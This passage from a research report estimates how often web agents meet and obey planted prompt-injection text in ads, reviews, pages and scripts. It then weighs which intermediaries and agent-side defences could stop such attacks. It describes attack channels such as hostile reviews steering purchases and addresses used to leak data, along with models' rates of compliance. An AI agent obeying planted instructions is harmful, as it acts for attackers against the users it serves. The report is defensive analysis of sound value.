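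The success rate after several attempts also sets limits on the average rate for a single attempt. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. The average rate for a single attempt was therefore between about 0.13%, if only one of the 15 attempts worked in each of those cases, and 2.0%, if all 15 did.

A single-attempt rate is appropriate when an agent reads a hostile review once. A many-attempt rate is better for judging whether a persistent attacker will find a text that works. Once attackers find such a text, they can plant it in many places. The risk to each agent that reads it then depends on that text's own success rate, which may be much higher than the average for all the texts the attacker tried.

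Public contests bring in many attackers with different ideas, who can find weaknesses that a developer's own testers miss. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large competition in indirect prompt injection, with authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US government bodies that test AI systems. The paper covers agents that process outside material such as emails, documents and code repositories, so web pages are only part of its subject. A contest's average success rate is harder to interpret, because contestants can abandon ideas that fail and repeat ones that work. Defenders learn more from whether any attack succeeded, and after how many attempts.

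### A model alone or a complete agent

Khodayari and colleagues tested models outside any agent, while StakeBench tested two agents with their usual interfaces. Huang and colleagues ran all eight models in the same simple agent, which makes the models easier to compare but leaves out protections that a commercial product might have.

Such protections can lower the rate considerably without making an agent safe. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For its Claude browser extension, Anthropic also tests four models without added safeguards, with the extension's original safeguards, and with improved ones. The attacker in that test tries and combines many techniques already known to work. Publishing results for all three conditions is good practice because it shows how much resistance a customer would lose by using the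 model in other software.

### Choosing a rate

| Question | Rate to start from |
|---|---|
| How often do the mostly crude texts already on the web affect a summary? | Khodayari and colleagues, plain text: 8.0% for small models, 2.4–3.4% for the rest |
| How often might a purpose-built hostile ad succeed once an agent has loaded it? | Huang and colleagues: the ad rate for the most similar model, between 0% and 38% |
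| How often might purpose-built reviews or listings succeed against a shopping agent that uses a model from 2025? | Wang and colleagues: 42–69% |
| Could a persistent attacker eventually get through? | A developer's many-attempt rate for the same model and setting |
| How well does a particular product resist? | A rate for that product with its safeguards on |

For an agent that reads HTML or a structured snapshot, the 1.1% that Khodayari and colleagues measured is a better starting point than their plain-text rates. The second and third rows are for skilled attackers and do not apply to crude texts.

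Anyone who multiplies a compliance rate by an exposure estimate also needs to know where the test began. In one StakeBench experiment, attacks meant to make BrowserUse buy a particular product succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started from the shop's home page and in 97.2% when it started at the planted text. Wang and colleagues conclude from the run records that the difference came from agents that failed before they reached the text. An exposure estimate already leaves out agents that never load the text, so the 97.2% rate is the right one to use, because multiplying by 70.8% would count those failures twice.

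## Combining the figures into an estimate of exposure

A compliance rate applies only once an agent has read hostile content. To estimate exposure, we also need to know how often hostile items appear and how many items the agent reads.

### The formula

Suppose each item has the same chance *p* of being hostile, and one item's being hostile makes no other item more or less likely to be. The chance of meeting at least one hostile item among *n* is then

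1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If *p* is the chance that one item is harmful, the chance that all *n* items are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An item can be an ad, a page or a review, as long as *p* and *n* refer to the same kind.

The expected number of hostile items is *n* × *p*. If this number is far below 1, it nearly equals the chance of encountering at least one. If it is large, that chance is close to 100%, so only the expected number is informative.

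### Fifty ads

Suppose someone reads ten articles about coffee grinders, with five ads on each page. That makes 50 impressions, a number chosen for illustration. Confiant found that one impression in 133 was dangerous or highly disruptive in 2025, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/133)⁵⁰ ≈ 31%

This is the chance of encountering an ad that is harmful or disruptive to people, not the chance of an attack on an agent. Nobody has published the share of ads that carry planted instructions, so we can't do the same calculation for agents.

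The result depends heavily on which company sold the ad space. Confiant compared 13 selling platforms in the first half of 2025. If all 50 ads came from the platform with the lowest rate, 0.005%, the chance would be about 0.25%. If they came from the platform with the highest rate, 1.46%, it would be about 52%.

The 31% is not comparable with those two results because the one-in-133 rate includes quality violations, such as ads with large files, while the platform rates cover only security violations. The average security rate of 0.32% gives 15%, which is higher than the result for most platforms because a few platforms raise the average. The median rate among the 13 platforms was 0.07%, which gives 3.4%.

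### Fifty million page loads

The best available rate for planted instructions comes from the archive scan by Khodayari and colleagues, who found them on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. At that rate, an agent that loaded 1,000 pages would have a 0.8% chance of loading at least one with planted instructions.

For a company whose agents load 50 million pages, the chance is practically 100%, so the expected number is more useful:

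50,000,000 × 9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 403 pages

The texts found in the scan are mainly meant to spoil an AI system's output, protect content or detect bots, so most of these pages would not be malicious in the usual sense of trying to rob or deceive a user.

Closed models followed planted instructions in an average of 0.6% of trials across four page representations. At that rate, the company's agents would follow the instructions on two or three of the 403 pages (403 × 0.6% = 2.4). The models only had to summarise a page in those trials, so this is not an estimate of harm.

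### Why the two results do not form a range

The two rates, 8 items per million and one in 133, measure different things, so they do not establish that an agent's exposure lies between them. The ad rate measures how much harmful or disruptive material advertising already carries to people. The page rate measures how many planted instructions a search for known phrases can find in an archive. A scam video with no text for AI systems counts only towards the ad rate, and a prank in a page's code counts only towards the page rate.

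The true rate of attacks on agents could be lower than both figures if few attackers target agents or if most agents never read the places where hostile text appears. But a particular agent could face a higher rate than either figure if it often visits a site where a user has posted hostile instructions in unfamiliar wording.

The two results are still useful for different decisions. The ad result shows that hostile advertisers can get material onto reputable pages, so a defender should not assume that ad review would stop planted instructions. The page result gives a company a rough idea of how many planted texts to expect in its own logs. If the logs show ten times as many, its agents may be visiting unusual sites, or someone may be targeting them.

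### How many pages agents load

Fifty million is roughly the agent traffic that one security company recorded in a month. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, which detects automated traffic, recorded 58.2 million requests from agentic browsers in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August. Loading one page can take several requests, so the number of pages was probably smaller. But DataDome sees only its own customers' sites, so the total for the whole web must be larger.

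The same article gives a much higher figure of nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter, about half of them from two Meta crawlers. Multiplying 25 billion by the page rate would give about 200,000 affected pages, but that estimate would mainly cover crawlers, which have no user's accounts or payment details for an attacker to misuse. IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026) cites an even broader Cloudflare figure, that bots of every kind make 57.6% of web requests.

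Web agents are still a very small share of visitors. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) analysed 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November and classified 0.2% as agents browsing for a person. Another 44% were other bots. Excluding those bots, about one in 300 visitors was an agent. The data come from Packer's own detection service, which is two months old and has a few dozen customers, many of whom probably signed up because they had a bot problem. The service detects only visitors that run scripts, so it misses search assistants that download a page's initial code without running its scripts.

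As a check, Packer used data from Microsoft Clarity, a website analytics service, which studied 5.2 million agent sessions on 230,511 sites and apps. That averages about 23 sessions per site or app, less than one a day. Clarity does not report total traffic, but Packer calculates that agents would make up 0.25% of sessions if the average site had 10,000 sessions a month, and 0.05% if it had 50,000.

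Growth in agent traffic could soon make all these numbers obsolete. Rijo reports that agent traffic on the sites HUMAN Security protects was 2.6 times as high in October as in September, and about eight times as high as in August. That followed growth of 7,851% in a year, according to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). If the 50 million page loads also grew 2.6-fold in a month, the expected number of affected pages would rise from about 400 to about 1,050, even if attackers planted no new text.

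The mix of agents can change just as quickly. According to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), Perplexity's Comet sent 40.7% of agent requests in August and the Claude extension for Chrome sent 22%. Both read frames from other sites in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, so most agent requests that month came from products that could probably read framed ads. By October, most requests came from Muse, which those tests did not include, so the share from agents that read framed ads may have changed greatly.

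### Testing independence

The formula treats 50 ads as 50 independent draws, but ads on the same page often come from the same platform, and one campaign may fill several spaces. In an extreme case, the five ads on each page would always be either all hostile or all harmless. The 50 impressions would amount to ten draws, and the chance of meeting at least one hostile ad at the 0.32% rate would fall from 15% to 3.2%. The expected number of hostile ads would stay the same, because a reader who met one would meet five.

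Differences between platforms affect individual readers' chances of meeting a hostile ad more than they affect the average chance. If 13 readers each saw 50 ads from a different platform, their average chance would be 11%. If each reader instead saw an even mix of ads from all 13 platforms, the average would be 13%. But in the first case, individual chances would range from 0.25% to 52%, so the average would describe few of the readers well.

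Clustering matters much more for planted instructions. The 9,676 affected pages were on only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Suppose a price-monitoring company chooses 1,000 hosts at random and loads 50,000 pages from each, again making 50 million page loads. The chance that at least one of its hosts carries a planted instruction is about 1.1%. If all hosts were the same size, a company that did choose an affected host would encounter planted instructions about 35,000 times.

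The expected number for an average company is still about 400, but hardly any company would be close to that. The number of instructions followed would be just as uneven. An agent that obeys a text once will probably obey the same text again, so the company's agents might follow none of the 35,000 instructions, or they might follow thousands.

### Comparing crawled pages with visited pages

Common Crawl counts each page once, however many people or agents visit it. Agents return to popular pages many times, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions on popular sites. This suggests that 403 is too high for an agent with ordinary habits.

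Exposure may also depend on the types of site that agents visit. In HUMAN Security's August data, 46% of agent traffic went to shops, 36.2% to media sites and 16.3% to travel sites. Shopping was one of the topics with raised rates of planted instructions even among some of the more popular sites, while air travel had comparatively low rates. An agent used for shopping may therefore encounter more pages with planted instructions than one used for travel, even if both load the same number of pages. The traffic data are biased because they cover only companies that pay HUMAN for protection.

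The archive also omits most social media posts and text that a site shows only to agents. These gaps make 403 too low, while the popularity effect makes it too high. We don't know which error is larger, so it is unsafe to treat 403 as a minimum or maximum for a particular agent.

### Allowing for blocked ads and blocked agents

Confiant's software blocked some of the ads it counted before they appeared on a page. This especially affects the one-in-133 rate, because the quality violations in it (0.43% of impressions) include only "confirmed interventions". If an intervention means a blocked ad, more than half of the ads behind the 31% result never reached a reader of a protected page.

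Confiant's mid-2025 edition reports that the software blocked an average of 0.44% of impressions, while 1.28% had a violation of either kind. If every blocked ad had a violation, the software stopped about a third of the ads with violations. Confiant does not report how many of the blocked ads had security violations. Since only 0.32% of impressions had one, the software could have blocked all of them or hardly any. The 15% result is therefore better evidence about pages without such software than about the pages where Confiant collected the data.

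Sites can also block the agent itself. In August, 21.9% of agent traffic was blocked on the sites HUMAN Security monitors. If sites blocked the same share of the 50 million page loads, agents would read about 39 million pages and encounter about 315 planted instructions instead of 403, counting one per page. The real reduction could be smaller, because agents may go to other sites when one blocks them.

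### Allowing for unequal harm

Both calculations count every hostile item equally, so a slow-loading ad counts as much as a fake bank, and a prank counts as much as an instruction to send money.

We can divide the 403 pages in the proportions that Khodayari and colleagues found in their combined set. About 43 pages would promote a product, source or person, and about five would contain a command that could damage a system if an agent ran it. We would expect only about 0.3 pages to contain a request for secrets or system instructions, so the company might well encounter none. These figures are rough because the combined set includes results from targeted searches of Censys and Shodan.

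The 0.6% is an average over all kinds of text, so it can't be reliably applied to the damaging commands on those five pages. Doing so would give an estimate of one obeyed command in about 1.7 billion page loads. A model that would follow a page's instruction to switch languages might still refuse to delete a database, and many agents have no access to one.

The type of page where an agent reads a planted instruction is also a poor guide to the harm. DataDome found that 8.9% of sampled requests from Muse reached sensitive pages, such as those for logging in, paying or filling in forms. An instruction planted on any other page can still cause harm, because the text of earlier pages can stay in the agent's history. For example, an instruction in a review may take effect later, at the checkout.

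Counting whole tasks therefore gives a better estimate of harm than counting single pages. In the Clarity study that Packer cites, 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout, while Rijo reports that only 1.9% of requests in HUMAN's October data did. Both figures could be right, because a session contains many requests. For example, both would hold if every session had 13 requests and a quarter of the sessions made one request to a checkout.

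### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. The ad rows start from 50 impressions at the average security rate, and the page rows start from 50 million page loads and the 0.6% compliance rate.

| Input changed | Starting result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Ads: 100 impressions instead of 50 | 15% | 27% |
| Ads: software blocks half of the hostile ads | 15% | 7.7% |
| Ads: cleanest or worst platform | 15% | 0.25% or 52% |
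| Ads: worst day recorded on any platform (7.39%) | 15% | 98% |
| Pages: sites block 21.9% of loads | 2.4 followed | 1.9 followed |
| Pages: traffic grows 2.6 times | 2.4 followed | 6.3 followed |
| Pages: true rate is ten times the archive's | 2.4 followed | 24 followed |
| Pages: small model reading plain text (8.0% compliance) | 2.4 followed | 32 followed |

For ads, exposure depends far more on the selling platform than on moderate changes in the number of impressions. The agent's design can matter even more. If every ad sits in a frame that the agent doesn't read, no ad text enters the model's input, whatever the platform's rate of malicious ads.

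The choice of model and page representation changes the result for pages about thirteenfold, and the company that runs the agent controls both. The true page rate could matter as much or more, but the tenfold increase in the table is only an illustration. The scan gives no upper limit on how many texts it missed.

### What to log

A company that runs web agents can replace most of these assumptions with its own data.

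| What to log | What it replaces |
|---|---|
| The address of every page read, including repeat visits | The archive's sample of pages |
| The exact text or image that entered the model's input | The assumption that the model receives everything on the page |
| The server that each ad came from, and where the ad leads | The average rate for all platforms |
| Page loads and ads that a site or a filter blocked | The assumption that every request succeeds |
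| Which pages belonged to the same task | The assumption of independence |
| What the agent did after reading suspicious text, and what it had permission to do | Another team's compliance rate, and the assumption of equal harm |

The record of the model's input is the most useful, because exposure depends on what the model received. A list of web addresses is not enough, since the ads and comments on a page may have changed by the time anyone checks it. But the record will contain users' private information, so the company has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

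Small samples can be falsely reassuring. At the archive's rate, a company would have to check about 370,000 randomly chosen page loads for a 95% chance of finding at least one planted instruction. If it checked 10,000 and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 300 per million, or 37 times the archive's rate.

A company can easily search all its logs for known phrases, but the search would miss planted instructions with unfamiliar wording, as the archive scans do. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of what the model received. Planted instructions cluster on a few hosts, so reviewers will learn more if they spread the sample across many sites and read a few pages from each.

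## Deciding which intermediaries can best stop an attack

A company's logs and filters protect only its own agents, but an intermediary such as an ad exchange or a search engine could stop hostile content before it reaches anyone's agents. A chokepoint is a party or system that much hostile content must pass through and that could block it. The best-known method for finding chokepoints comes from research on email spam.

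### How researchers found the chokepoint in spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced everything a spammer needed to earn money, whereas most defences against spam filtered the messages. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and recorded which companies had registered the domains and hosted the servers. They also made more than 100 purchases, including medicines, imitation watches and software, to learn which banks took the payments.

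One registrar, a company that sells domain names, handled almost 40% of the advertised domains. It was a weak chokepoint because spammers could buy new domains in bulk for less than $1 each and switch registrars easily. Hosting was even easier to replace, but payment processing was much harder. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods, and a seller needed days or weeks to open an account at another bank. The researchers kept buying goods for four more months and found only one new bank.

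The 95% figure is weighted by spam volume, not by sales. The researchers also assumed that sites in the same sales programme used the same bank, and their purchases supported this with two exceptions.

### What happened when banks came under pressure

In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on selling medicines and counterfeit goods. Brand owners also began making test purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks, which could fine the sellers' banks. No new law required this. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) explains that copyright and trademark owners had failed to get such a law, and that the US executive branch then secured the payment companies' voluntary cooperation.

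In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years. Whenever a programme stopped using a bank account, the researchers recorded what happened to their next purchase.

| Result of the next purchase | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
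| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. The share that stopped selling differed by only three points, which could easily be chance. But changing banks was expensive, because banks held back part of a risky seller's revenue and the seller could lose more than $1 million of it.

Sellers of counterfeit software did much worse. Members of Russian-language forums reported in late 2011 that all the software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the closures to a persistent campaign that covered every programme and pursued each new account. Complaints against medicine sellers were less thorough, and more of those sellers survived.

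The surviving sellers found ways to keep taking payments. Some demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, although one seller's marketer complained that only about 10% of orders then went through. Others misdescribed their business to the bank. The share of medicine payments with the wrong business category rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% by the end of the study.

Switching to other payment methods did not save most sellers, because their customers had to switch too. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) studied the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted the service's access to PayPal, it turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch.

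That result may not carry over to AI agents. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet may be less reluctant than a human customer to use it, and both Zscaler and press reports describe sites that ask agents for cryptocurrency payments. Attacks that plant text to promote a product or obtain private data may need no payment. Banks can therefore help stop fake shops that take cards, but they cannot stop attacks on agents in general.

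### Five tests for a chokepoint

The spam research suggests five questions to ask about any intermediary.

| Test | Evidence from the spam trade |
|---|---|
| How much hostile content passes this point? | Three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods |
| Can the party see it? | Test purchases linked each site to a bank account |
| How easily can attackers go elsewhere? | A new account took days or weeks, a new domain minutes |
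| Does the party have reason to act? | Card networks could fine a bank or exclude it |
| What legitimate content would be lost? | Probably little, because brand owners identified counterfeits of their own products |

Levchenko and colleagues compared intermediaries by how concentrated they were and how much it cost to replace them. The other three questions come mainly from events after 2011.

One bad answer can outweigh the rest, so the answers should not be averaged into a score. For example, a registrar that handles 40% of hostile domains can do little to stop an attack if the attacker can replace each domain for a dollar.

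### Ad exchanges and advertiser verification

Buying platforms and ad exchanges can both stop a hostile ad before it reaches a page. How strictly they enforce their rules probably matters, since Confiant found a wide gap in security violations between selling platforms. The gap doesn't prove that stricter enforcement works, because attackers may prefer platforms that reach more people.

Advertiser verification means checking who an advertiser is before accepting its ads. The buying platform is better placed than an exchange to do this because it has the advertiser's account. Verification has an advantage against planted instructions because it does not depend on recognising them.

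Checking content is still useful, and platforms increasingly leave it to AI. The trade publication PPC Land reports that by the end of 2025, Google was using its Gemini models to review most responsive search ads, the main search ad format, as soon as advertisers submitted them. Attackers have targeted AI ad reviewers with planted instructions, although Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success.

The best before-and-after evidence on verification comes from Taiwan, which in 2024 demanded that Meta and other large platforms verify all advertisers. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, draws on internal Meta documents. Meta calculated that about 18% of its advertising revenue in Taiwan had come from ads that broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. In tests, Meta found that verification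 immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that required it.

Taiwan's government reports much larger falls over about a year, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for identity impersonation. But it had also built an AI system to scan ads, opened a reporting portal and formed partnerships to detect scams, and its figures cover particular kinds of scam. Meta's 29% is therefore a better guide to the effect of verification alone, although it is the largest effect found, not the average.

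Google's results are harder to interpret. Reports of scam ads impersonating public figures fell by 90%, but Google had also changed its rules and permanently suspended more than 700,000 accounts, so verification may have contributed little to the drop. According to PPC Land, verified advertisers supplied over 90% of the ads people saw on Google in 2024, but Google had the highest rate of security violations in Confiant's data for early 2025. The two figures may cover different ads, but they suggest that widespread verification does not guarantee a low rate of violations.

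These results show that identity checks can reduce scams aimed at people. They are the closest available evidence, though none of them measures planted instructions.

### Objections to verification

Verifying advertisers in one country can move hostile ads to other countries instead of stopping them. When Taiwan's rules blocked an advertiser's ads there, Meta's system showed them more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Meta's staff wrote that the harm would move with the ads and concluded that verification had to apply worldwide. Agents make this problem worse, because a Taiwanese user's agent may run in an American data centre and receive ads meant for Americans.

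Advertisers can also change platforms. The campaign group Check My Ads argues that scammers do this because platforms have no common verification process (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026).

A second weakness is that the verified person may not be the one behind the ad. An attacker can steal an identity or take over an established account, as in the hijacked campaign that Confiant found. An attacker can also work through an intermediary. A reporter wrote in Taipei Times (2025) about getting access to Meta advertising accounts through resellers for an experiment. However, the reporter could not choose Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification.

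A Reuters investigation into Chinese advertising on Meta's platforms found that more than 75% of harmful ad spending came from accounts with special protections for Meta's partners (described in Fortune, 2025). Verifying only an ad agency would miss its customers, so platforms also need to verify the company whose product or message appears in the ad, and watch for sudden changes in accounts they have already approved.

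Honest advertisers bear some of the cost of verification. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 each. If the platform passes on that charge, it is trivial for a car maker but not for a coffee shop that spends $50 on a single campaign. Small firms may also lack the right documents, or lose sales while they wait for approval.

Wrongful suspension can cost a business more than the check itself. Google reports that it reduced incorrect suspensions by 80% and now resolves 99% of appeals within 24 hours. Appeals used to take days or weeks, during which a business could not advertise. But we can't tell from these percentages how many honest advertisers still lose access.

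### Whether ad platforms have reason to act

Ad platforms earn money from the ads they would have to reject. According to Horwitz and Tham, Meta estimated in internal documents from late 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices, which discourages them but also earns Meta more from each ad that still runs.

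The same incentive affects verification. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion at its 2024 revenue. The documents do not show how much of that loss would come from scammers and how much from honest firms. Meta could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks, but it chose to wait until laws required it.

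Taiwan changed Meta's incentives by threatening a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit there, and Meta complied. It paid only about $590,000 in fines in 2025, so the threat seems to have influenced Meta more than the fines it actually paid.

Meta disputes this. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet", that 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified, and that users' reports of scams had halved in a year. *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Stone as saying that Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This is a weaker claim than Google's, which is that it removes bad ads before anyone sees them, because an ad can run for days before someone reports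 it.

Outsiders may struggle to check such claims. In Japan, Meta's staff identified the searches that people ran to find scams in its public ad library, repeated them, and deleted the suspicious ads they found. This removed real scams, but it made the remaining problem look smaller to anyone who ran the same searches. Regulators therefore need random samples of ads, or data that the platform cannot prepare in advance.

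### Script suppliers and content networks

A script supplier controls its own file, and a content network delivers pages and files for many companies' sites, so either can stop an attack for all its customers at once. But the supplier may itself be compromised, as in the polyfill.io case, so sites cannot rely on it alone.

Content networks can see the pages they deliver but may not recognise hostile code in them. Cloudflare and the registrar Namecheap helped end the polyfill.io attack only after another company had reported it. Content networks have good reason to act, because a network that lets attackers alter a shop's pages could lose the shop's business.

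Attackers can't easily find another supplier whose scripts already run on hundreds of thousands of sites, so a popular supplier is worth protecting carefully. The main danger of blocking its script is that every site that depends on it could break. Replacing the script with a safe copy avoids most of the damage, but many commercial scripts have no independent copy.

Networks can do much less about a planted review or a false price. They would have to judge what customers' pages mean, and a mistake could remove legitimate text from many sites.

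### Search engines

Search engines are most useful against sites that attackers build themselves, because these sites have no established visitors and need a way to attract agents. A search engine can remove such a page from its results without the site's cooperation. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that a few malicious domains accounted for most of the appearances they recorded, so removing those few could prevent many visits.

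A search engine already stores the text it needs to check, but it may miss instructions that a site shows only to certain agents. It also cannot stop an agent from following a link in an email or an ad. An attacker can buy a new domain, but getting the new site to rank takes longer than registering it.

A search engine that removed every page containing a known attack phrase would hide more harmless passages than planted instructions, judging by the false alarms in the archive search by Khodayari and colleagues. It could instead use the phrases to choose pages for closer review, and withhold suspicious pages from agents while still showing them to people.

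### Review platforms

Everything users post on a review site or marketplace passes through the platform before other users or their agents see it. The platform can also observe how reviewers behave, so it is best placed to find coordinated false reviews.

A platform that hosts user posts controls only its own site, but an attacker who moves elsewhere may lose the audience. For example, a hostile review of a coffee grinder is most useful to the attacker on the page where agents look for that grinder. Opening another account is easier than moving to another platform, so checks on new accounts matter as much as checks on text.

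Filtering out commands addressed to AI systems should block relatively few honest reviews, because few genuine customers have reason to include them. Some will, for example when reviewing an AI product, so a platform could hold posts containing commands for a person to read. False claims are harder to filter because stricter removal would also silence honest customers, especially those whose complaints look unusual.

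Platforms depend on readers' trust, but they also benefit from having many reviews and sellers. Their incentive to stop an attack may be weakest when a false review harms only a competing seller.

### Domain registrars

A registrar can disable a whole domain. It usually sees who bought the domain but not what its pages contain, so it needs reports from other people, and some registrars in the spam study seemed indifferent to complaints. A banned customer also had many alternatives, since about 900 registrars were accredited for the main international domain endings in 2011.

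Suspending a domain is more effective when the attacker needs that particular name. A spammer could replace a domain within minutes. Namecheap's suspension of polyfill.io was unusually effective because hundreds of thousands of pages contained that exact address, so the owner could not switch to another. A fake shop is an intermediate case, since it can reopen at a new address but loses its search ranking and any links from other sites.

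Suspension is rarely appropriate when an attacker has posted on someone else's site, because it could remove a whole marketplace over one listing. It would also be excessive for most of the planted instructions in the archive, which site owners added to their own pages, often to protect their content.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission stated in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) that Meta had failed to do this for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. It suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. The finding is preliminary, and Meta rejects it. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, about $9.9 billion at Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta's highest estimate of the cost of verifying all advertisers, including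 lost revenue, was about the same.

EU negotiators also reached a provisional deal on payment services in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Payment services deal*, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it will have to compensate payment companies that have refunded the victims. The summary mentions only platforms, but *Payment Services Directive 3*, an analysis by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes this liability as applying to search engines too. Advertisers of financial services will have to show very large platforms and search engines that they have permission to offer those services or are exempt.

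The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain large social media and search services to use proportionate systems to keep individuals from encountering fraudulent paid ads, and to remove the ads quickly once they know about them. The regulator, Ofcom, decides which services these duties cover and has introduced the Act's duties in stages.

The US relies more on general consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and in December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads. Meta contests the suit. In September 2026, Check My Ads was still campaigning for mandatory advertiser verification, with a model bill for states to adopt.

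None of these duties was written for content aimed at machines. General fraud rules could cover a planted instruction used to steal money, because the victim is a person even if an agent read the text. The UK duty is less certain to apply because it concerns ads that individuals encounter, and a platform might argue that this excludes an ad read only by an agent.

Disclosure rules have a similar gap. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that US and EU rules assume a user sees an ad beside its label. When an ad reaches an agent through a tool, the user sees only what the model includes in its response, so even a correct label may never reach the user.

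### Comparing the intermediaries

Each intermediary in the table controls only some of the routes to an agent, so none handles as much of the problem as three banks did in the spam trade. Buying platforms and review platforms are the best places to start, because they can act before content is published and have evidence an agent lacks about the account behind it. Search engines come next, especially for tasks that take agents to unfamiliar sites. Content networks and registrars are most useful once someone has identified an attack, because they can then stop it on many sites within hours.

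| Intermediary | Hostile content that passes it | What it can see | Attackers' alternatives | Reason to act | Legitimate content at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying platforms and ad exchanges | Ads sold by auction | The ad; buying platforms also see the account | Other platforms, countries or borrowed accounts | Mixed, because hostile ads bring revenue | Small firms' ads |
| Script suppliers and content networks | Shared scripts and customers' pages | Code and text, though not always that they are hostile | Few equally popular suppliers | Strong, because customers could leave | Sites that need a blocked script |
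| Search engines | Pages that agents find by searching | Page text, unless the site shows agents something else | New domains, links and ads | Moderate, and rising if EU liability takes effect | Pages that explain attacks |
| Review platforms | Posts and listings on their own sites | The text and the account's behaviour | New accounts, or sites with a different audience | Moderate, because they need trust but also content | Honest but unusual reviews |
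| Domain registrars | Sites on domains they manage | The customer and the domain, but usually not the pages | Usually a new domain within minutes | Varies widely | Everything on a suspended domain |

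## Protecting the agent and testing the protection

Each intermediary controls only some of the routes to an agent, but content from every route passes through the agent's own software. An ad, an altered script, a fake shop or a hostile review can affect an agent only if its content enters the model's input. The company that builds the agent can therefore intervene both when content comes in and before the agent acts.

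But the company cannot rely on its software to recognise hostile text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and says it will probably never be fully solved. Brave has warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable, according to Fortune (2025). Models have since become much better at refusing planted commands, but a false review may not contain a command. Developers therefore combine filters with limits on what an agent can do if the filters fail.

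### Refusing known bad sites

Chrome checks sites against Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous web addresses, and uses AI on the user's device to look for scams. When the agent's model writes a web address itself, Chrome opens it only if it is a known, public address. Parker says this stops the model from sending an attacker private data by putting the data in an address. The rule should also block many addresses that models invent.

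These checks work best against fake shops and scam pages that someone has already reported. Parker gives no figure for how many hostile sites the checks stop. An agent may reach a new hostile site well before any list includes it, as the 2019 study of push ads showed.

Such a blocklist probably interferes with little useful work, because few tasks require the sites on it. But it can't block a hostile review without also blocking the shopping site where the review appears.

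A hostile site may also attack the browser itself. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. Developers could reduce this risk by releasing the fixes sooner.

### Removing ads and outside frames

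A browser that withholds frames from other sites keeps the agent from reading any instructions planted in them, including those a filter would miss. Chrome's first implementation fell short of this design because it tracked which sites the agent may click or type on, but not which sites it may read.

Shops also use frames for payment forms, maps and booking calendars, so removing every frame could stop an agent from completing a purchase. An agent looking for discounts may also need to read the ads.

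Ad blockers suit some channels much better than others. EasyList, a blocking list meant for ordinary web pages, matched only 4.5% of the ad links found in tool results. Pouryousef and colleagues explain that nearly half of the links start at an address belonging to the tool's operator. Many others lead directly to a shop, with a code in the address that can earn someone a commission. Blocking those addresses would also block the operator's or the shop's ordinary content. Sponsored listings that a marketplace serves from its own site pose the same problem.

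### Keeping the cues that mark hidden text

A page's code often shows that planted text is hidden from human visitors. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, giving models HTML instead of plain text cut compliance with planted instructions by about 70%, but a fifth of the HTML trials produced no usable output. Planted instructions are so rare that if harmless pages caused failures at a similar rate, a company would lose far more work to those failures than it protected from attacks. The trade-off is better for models that handle long inputs well.

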